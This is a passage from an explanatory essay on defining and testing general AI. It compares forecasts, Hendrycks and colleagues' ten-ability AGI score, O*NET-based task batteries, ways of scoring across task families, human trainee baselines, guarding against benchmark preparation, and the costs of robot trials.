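| Date of forecast | Median date for a general AI system | Middle half |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | – |
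| June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 |
| October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The median forecast moved more than two years earlier between June and October 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in that period, which may have influenced forecasters, but the figures don't include their reasons. The October median was still seven months later than the one in February 2025. About 1,900 people had contributed by October, and the middle half of the forecasts still covered more than eight years.

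Metaculus has an easier question on what it now calls "weakly general AI". The median forecast in October was 3 September 2027. An earlier version, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets four tests that need no robot. The system must pass a Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize and score 90% on interpreting sentences that require common sense. It must also match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

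The easier question has no robot task, which probably explains part of the three-year gap between the two forecasts, though its Turing test is also less demanding.

The easier question limits practice to fewer than ten SAT papers and less than 100 hours of play on the Atari game. The harder question has no such limits, and its car, exam and programming problems are all public. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the possibility that a rigid model, unable to develop new capabilities for itself, could pass the harder test. Traders put the chance that the question was too weak at 76%, but only seven people had traded. The argument is more persuasive than the 76% estimate, because a company could spend years preparing a system for exactly these tasks.

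### Ten mental abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues took a broader approach but covered only mental work. They started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing more than a century of test results to find which abilities tend to go together. Their *AGI score* gives up to ten points for each of ten abilities. A score of 100% would mean a system matched a well-educated adult highly proficient in all ten.

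| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a geometry problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
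| Storing long-term memories | Summarise the end of a story read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List uses of a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after it has been turned | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

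Each ability is divided into smaller parts. Within on-the-spot reasoning, where Hendrycks and colleagues place ARC, finding a rule from examples is worth four points out of 100 and adapting to feedback is worth one. A system that went from zero to perfect on both parts would gain only five points, though the same improvement would matter far more under ARC Prize's definition of AGI.

The AGI score has no fixed set of questions. The paper describes tasks and gives examples, and graders can choose the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder to train a system for the tests than for a published exam. But two graders may give the same system different scores, so a small difference between two systems' scores means little unless the same people tested both.

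GPT-5's score of 57% is from 2025 and is a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero on storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

Developers can partly hide this weakness by giving a model a very large amount of text to read at once. A legal assistant that rereads the case file every morning may seem to remember yesterday's meeting. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds *capability contortions*, and argue that this one fails when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience. A work test with only one-day tasks could easily miss the problem, so at least one job should run for several weeks.

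The AGI score leaves out physical skills and specialised job knowledge, so a machine could score 100% and still be unable to fit a tap or draft a contract that a law firm would accept. The score's examples are also in English, and its designers don't offer it as a prediction of automation.

### Drawing tasks from a list of jobs

O*NET, a database from the US Department of Labor, describes the tasks involved in more than 900 occupations. Sanctuary AI, a Canadian company that builds humanoid robots, has drawn both physical and office tasks from it. Because the company is measuring its own machines, independent examiners would need to confirm a high score.

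O*NET is still a good starting point because it covers roofers as well as accountants. People who design a test from scratch tend to include whatever is easy to test, usually computer work. With O*NET, examiners can instead draw occupations at random, and then tasks within each occupation.

Test designers have to decide how likely each occupation is to come up. If all occupations have an equal chance, a rare speciality counts as much as a job that millions of people do. Weighting occupations by their number of workers would better estimate how much of the economy's work a machine could do, but common jobs would then dominate the test, and a machine might pass without being tested on anything unusual.

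An O*NET entry needs more detail before examiners can use it as a test. If they draw "repair leaking pipes", someone has to supply the pipes, decide which tools the machine may use, and define a successful repair. The database mostly describes paid work in the United States, so it is less suitable for a definition of AGI that includes raising a child or getting on with neighbours.

### Turning many results into one verdict

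Suppose a test has ten families of tasks, eight from office work and two from physical work. System A succeeds at 95% of the office tasks and 20% of the physical ones. System B succeeds at 80% of both kinds. System C succeeds at 95% of the tasks in nine families and at none in the tenth.

| System | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | At least 75% in every family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: eight at 95%, two at 20% | 80% | 70% | 20% | Fail |
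| B: ten at 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | Pass |
| C: nine at 95%, one at 0% | 85.5% | 0% | 0% | Fail |

The ordinary mean gives A and B the same score and ranks C above both. This is reasonable if an employer can give the machine only the work it does well. It is misleading in a test of general ability, because a high mean can hide that A can barely do physical work.

The mean also depends on how the designer divides the work into families. If the same battery had five office families and five physical ones, A would score 57.5% instead of 80%, without any change in what it can do. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their equal weights are one of many reasonable choices.

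The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. It penalises uneven results, which is why A drops to 70%. But a single zero reduces the whole score to zero. Because neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 can store long-term memories, both would get 0% on the AGI score by this method, which would hide the large difference between them.

The minimum identifies the weakest family but ignores the others. It also depends heavily on luck when each family has only a few trials, because the lowest of ten results will often be the unluckiest.

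A rule that a machine must pass every task fits the idea of generality best, but it is harsh on a system that makes occasional mistakes. If a machine has a 95% chance of success at each of 20 independent tasks, its chance of passing all of them is:

0.95^20 = 0.36, or 36%

A competent person with the same success rate would fail nearly two-thirds of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, she would need to succeed at about 99.5% of such tasks.

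Allowing three failures in 20 raises the chance of passing to 98%, but it also passes a machine that does 17 tasks perfectly and can never do the other three. Marcus and Brundage's rule, under which a machine has to complete at least eight of ten very different tasks, has the same weakness, because the two failures it allows might be slips or might be on the only two tasks that require hands.

Examiners can separate slips from missing abilities by giving each family 20 different tasks and requiring at least 16 successes in each. A machine that succeeds 95% of the time in every family would pass all ten about 97% of the time. System A would have practically no chance, because a machine that succeeds 20% of the time almost never gets 16 out of 20. However, the battery would need 200 trials instead of 20.

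The threshold of 16 is arbitrary, and people might find it trivial in one family of tasks and very hard in another. A threshold based on people's results on the same tasks would be better.

### No person could pass every job

Almost no human could pass a test that included surgery, plumbing and law. That is a problem if AGI is defined by comparison with one educated adult, because a test that nearly every adult fails can't measure what adults have in common. It is less of a problem under OpenAI's Charter, which doesn't compare the machine with any one person.

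Most adults can learn a job they have never done. Examiners could therefore draw ten jobs that a beginner can learn quickly, such as packing orders or answering customers' emails, and allow 40 hours of training for each. They would recruit a separate group of beginners for each job. The machine would get the same manuals, demonstrations and feedback as the beginners, and would have to do at least as well as the median trainee in every group.

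Examiners could use a fresh copy of the same system for each job, so the machine wouldn't need to remember ten jobs at once, which no trainee has to do either. To test for lasting memory, they could have one copy learn two jobs in succession and then retest it on the first.

Even if people and machines train for the same 40 hours, a company could run thousands of simulated robots in that time and give its machine several lifetimes of practice. The examiners would need to cap the number of practice attempts as well as the time, much as Metaculus' easier question caps the hours of Atari play. They should also test both the people and the machine before training begins, to separate new learning from existing skill.

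This remedy doesn't work for surgery or law, because beginners can't learn either profession in a week. The examiners could instead recruit qualified people and give them something new to learn. Lawyers might study the rules of an invented insurance scheme and then advise clients on it, and surgeons might practise with an unfamiliar instrument on artificial tissue. The machine would do the same work, with its earlier training taking the place of their qualifications.

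The comparison would then show whether the machine can extend professional knowledge as well as a professional can, but not whether it acquired that knowledge efficiently, as ARC Prize's definition requires. Examiners would also have to decide how many professions the machine must match. Requiring most professions would suit the Charter, but would be too demanding for a definition based on one adult, since an adult rarely qualifies for more than one or two.

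### Published tasks and private preparation

Fixed tasks lose their value quickly. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast discussion, estimates that most AI benchmarks approach saturation within months and that very good ones last a year or two. Some of that is real progress, but developers can also train on a public list of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions or replacing them with similar ones, which helps against memorised answers but helps less when a robot's developers have practised with the same model car for a year.

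Drawing tasks at random after the developer has frozen the system is a stronger defence. Imagine a list of 1,000 tasks, of which a company has prepared its machine for 300. The machine succeeds in 95% of those and 30% of the rest. If the company can choose what to demonstrate, it will report 95%. If examiners draw from the whole list, the expected score is:

0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 30% = 49.5%

The company still benefits from its preparation, but only in proportion to how much of the list it covered. If it prepared for all 1,000 tasks, random sampling from the list would no longer reveal that the machine depended on preparation. Someone who defines AGI by useful work might not mind, since the machine could do everything on the list. Someone who wants to test the machine's ability to learn would need tasks from outside the list, or changes to the rules of a familiar job.

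A frozen system must still be able to learn a job, so the rule should forbid the developer to update it after the draw but allow it to store memories or adjust itself during training. This is difficult to enforce when the system runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer could see the tasks as they arrive and secretly help. Examiners would need to run the system themselves or monitor every connection to it.

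Random draws also make some tests harder than others, so a machine that passes in March might have failed with the tasks drawn in June. Comparing the machine with people who did the same tasks largely corrects for this, since an unusually hard draw should lower the people's scores too.

### Robot bodies and the cost of trials

If a robot fails a single physical task, examiners can check whether its hardware is the cause by having a person operate it remotely. A random battery of tasks, however, will include some that the robot cannot do no matter who controls it.

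If skilled operators can do only 60 of 100 physical tasks, examiners could exclude the other 40 when judging the AI's mental ability, but they should then limit their conclusion to the kinds of work in the remaining 60. Someone deciding whether machines can take over jobs should count the 40 as failures. Examiners can publish both figures, as long as nobody presents the more flattering one as the answer to both questions.

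Physical trials also cost more than questions on a screen. Suppose five families of physical tasks have 20 trials each, and every trial takes two staff four hours, including travel and cleaning up. At $50 an hour per person, the 100 trials would cost $40,000, about one and a half times the $26,098 that one of Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost.

The human baseline would be the larger expense. Ten groups of ten trainees, each trainee paid $25 an hour for 40 hours of training, would cost $100,000, not including the instructors' pay. Examiners could spread this cost by testing several companies' systems on the same draw at the same time. Reusing the baseline a year later would be even cheaper, but the tasks might have leaked by then.

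Examiners can also stop early, because under the rule of 16 successes in 20, a machine has failed a family once it makes five mistakes. A machine that succeeds 20% of the time would fail after about six trials on average, which saves about two-thirds of the work. Simulated trials could screen out hopeless systems with even less work, provided that examiners had checked that systems that fail in the simulation usually fail with real objects too.

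### Conditions for a credible battery

These remedies lead to six conditions:

- The tasks come from a stated range of jobs that includes both physical and office work.
- Outside examiners draw them at random after the developer freezes the system.
- The machine has to learn something new, and people who receive the same training set the standard.
- Every family has enough trials to separate slips from missing abilities, and a high score in one can't cancel a failure in another.
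- In physical tasks, a person operating the same robot provides a check on the hardware.
- The examiners publish results for every family, along with the costs and any human help.

In the next table, "open" means that the proposal leaves the matter undecided or that the company hasn't clearly specified it.

| Condition | Metaculus question | AGI score | Sanctuary AI's use of O*NET | Remote Labor Index | Turing-AGI test |
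|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical and office work | Partly: one physical task | No physical work | Yes | Remote work only | Remote work only |
| Random tasks after a freeze | No | No, but graders can choose new questions | Open | No, a fixed set of projects | Partly: a judge chooses secret tasks |
| New learning, with equally trained people | No | Tests memory and adaptation, but not training for a job | Open | No | Yes |
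| Enough trials and a minimum in each family | No, one demonstration can be enough | Only a score of 100% requires every ability | Open | Many projects, but one overall percentage | Open |
| Human operator of the same robot | No | Not applicable | Open | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Outside examiners and full results | Not required | Recommends full results; anyone can grade | No, the company's own measure | Outside evaluators | Outside judge; reporting open |

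None of the five meets all the conditions. Ng's Turing-AGI test handles learning best, because the human and the machine train for the same unfamiliar job, but it covers only work that a computer can do remotely. O*NET could supply the missing physical jobs and a way of selecting them that neither the judge nor the developer controls. The combined test would still need a rule for how many jobs a machine must learn. The database can't supply that number, because it depends on whether AGI means matching one adult or doing most of the work in the economy.
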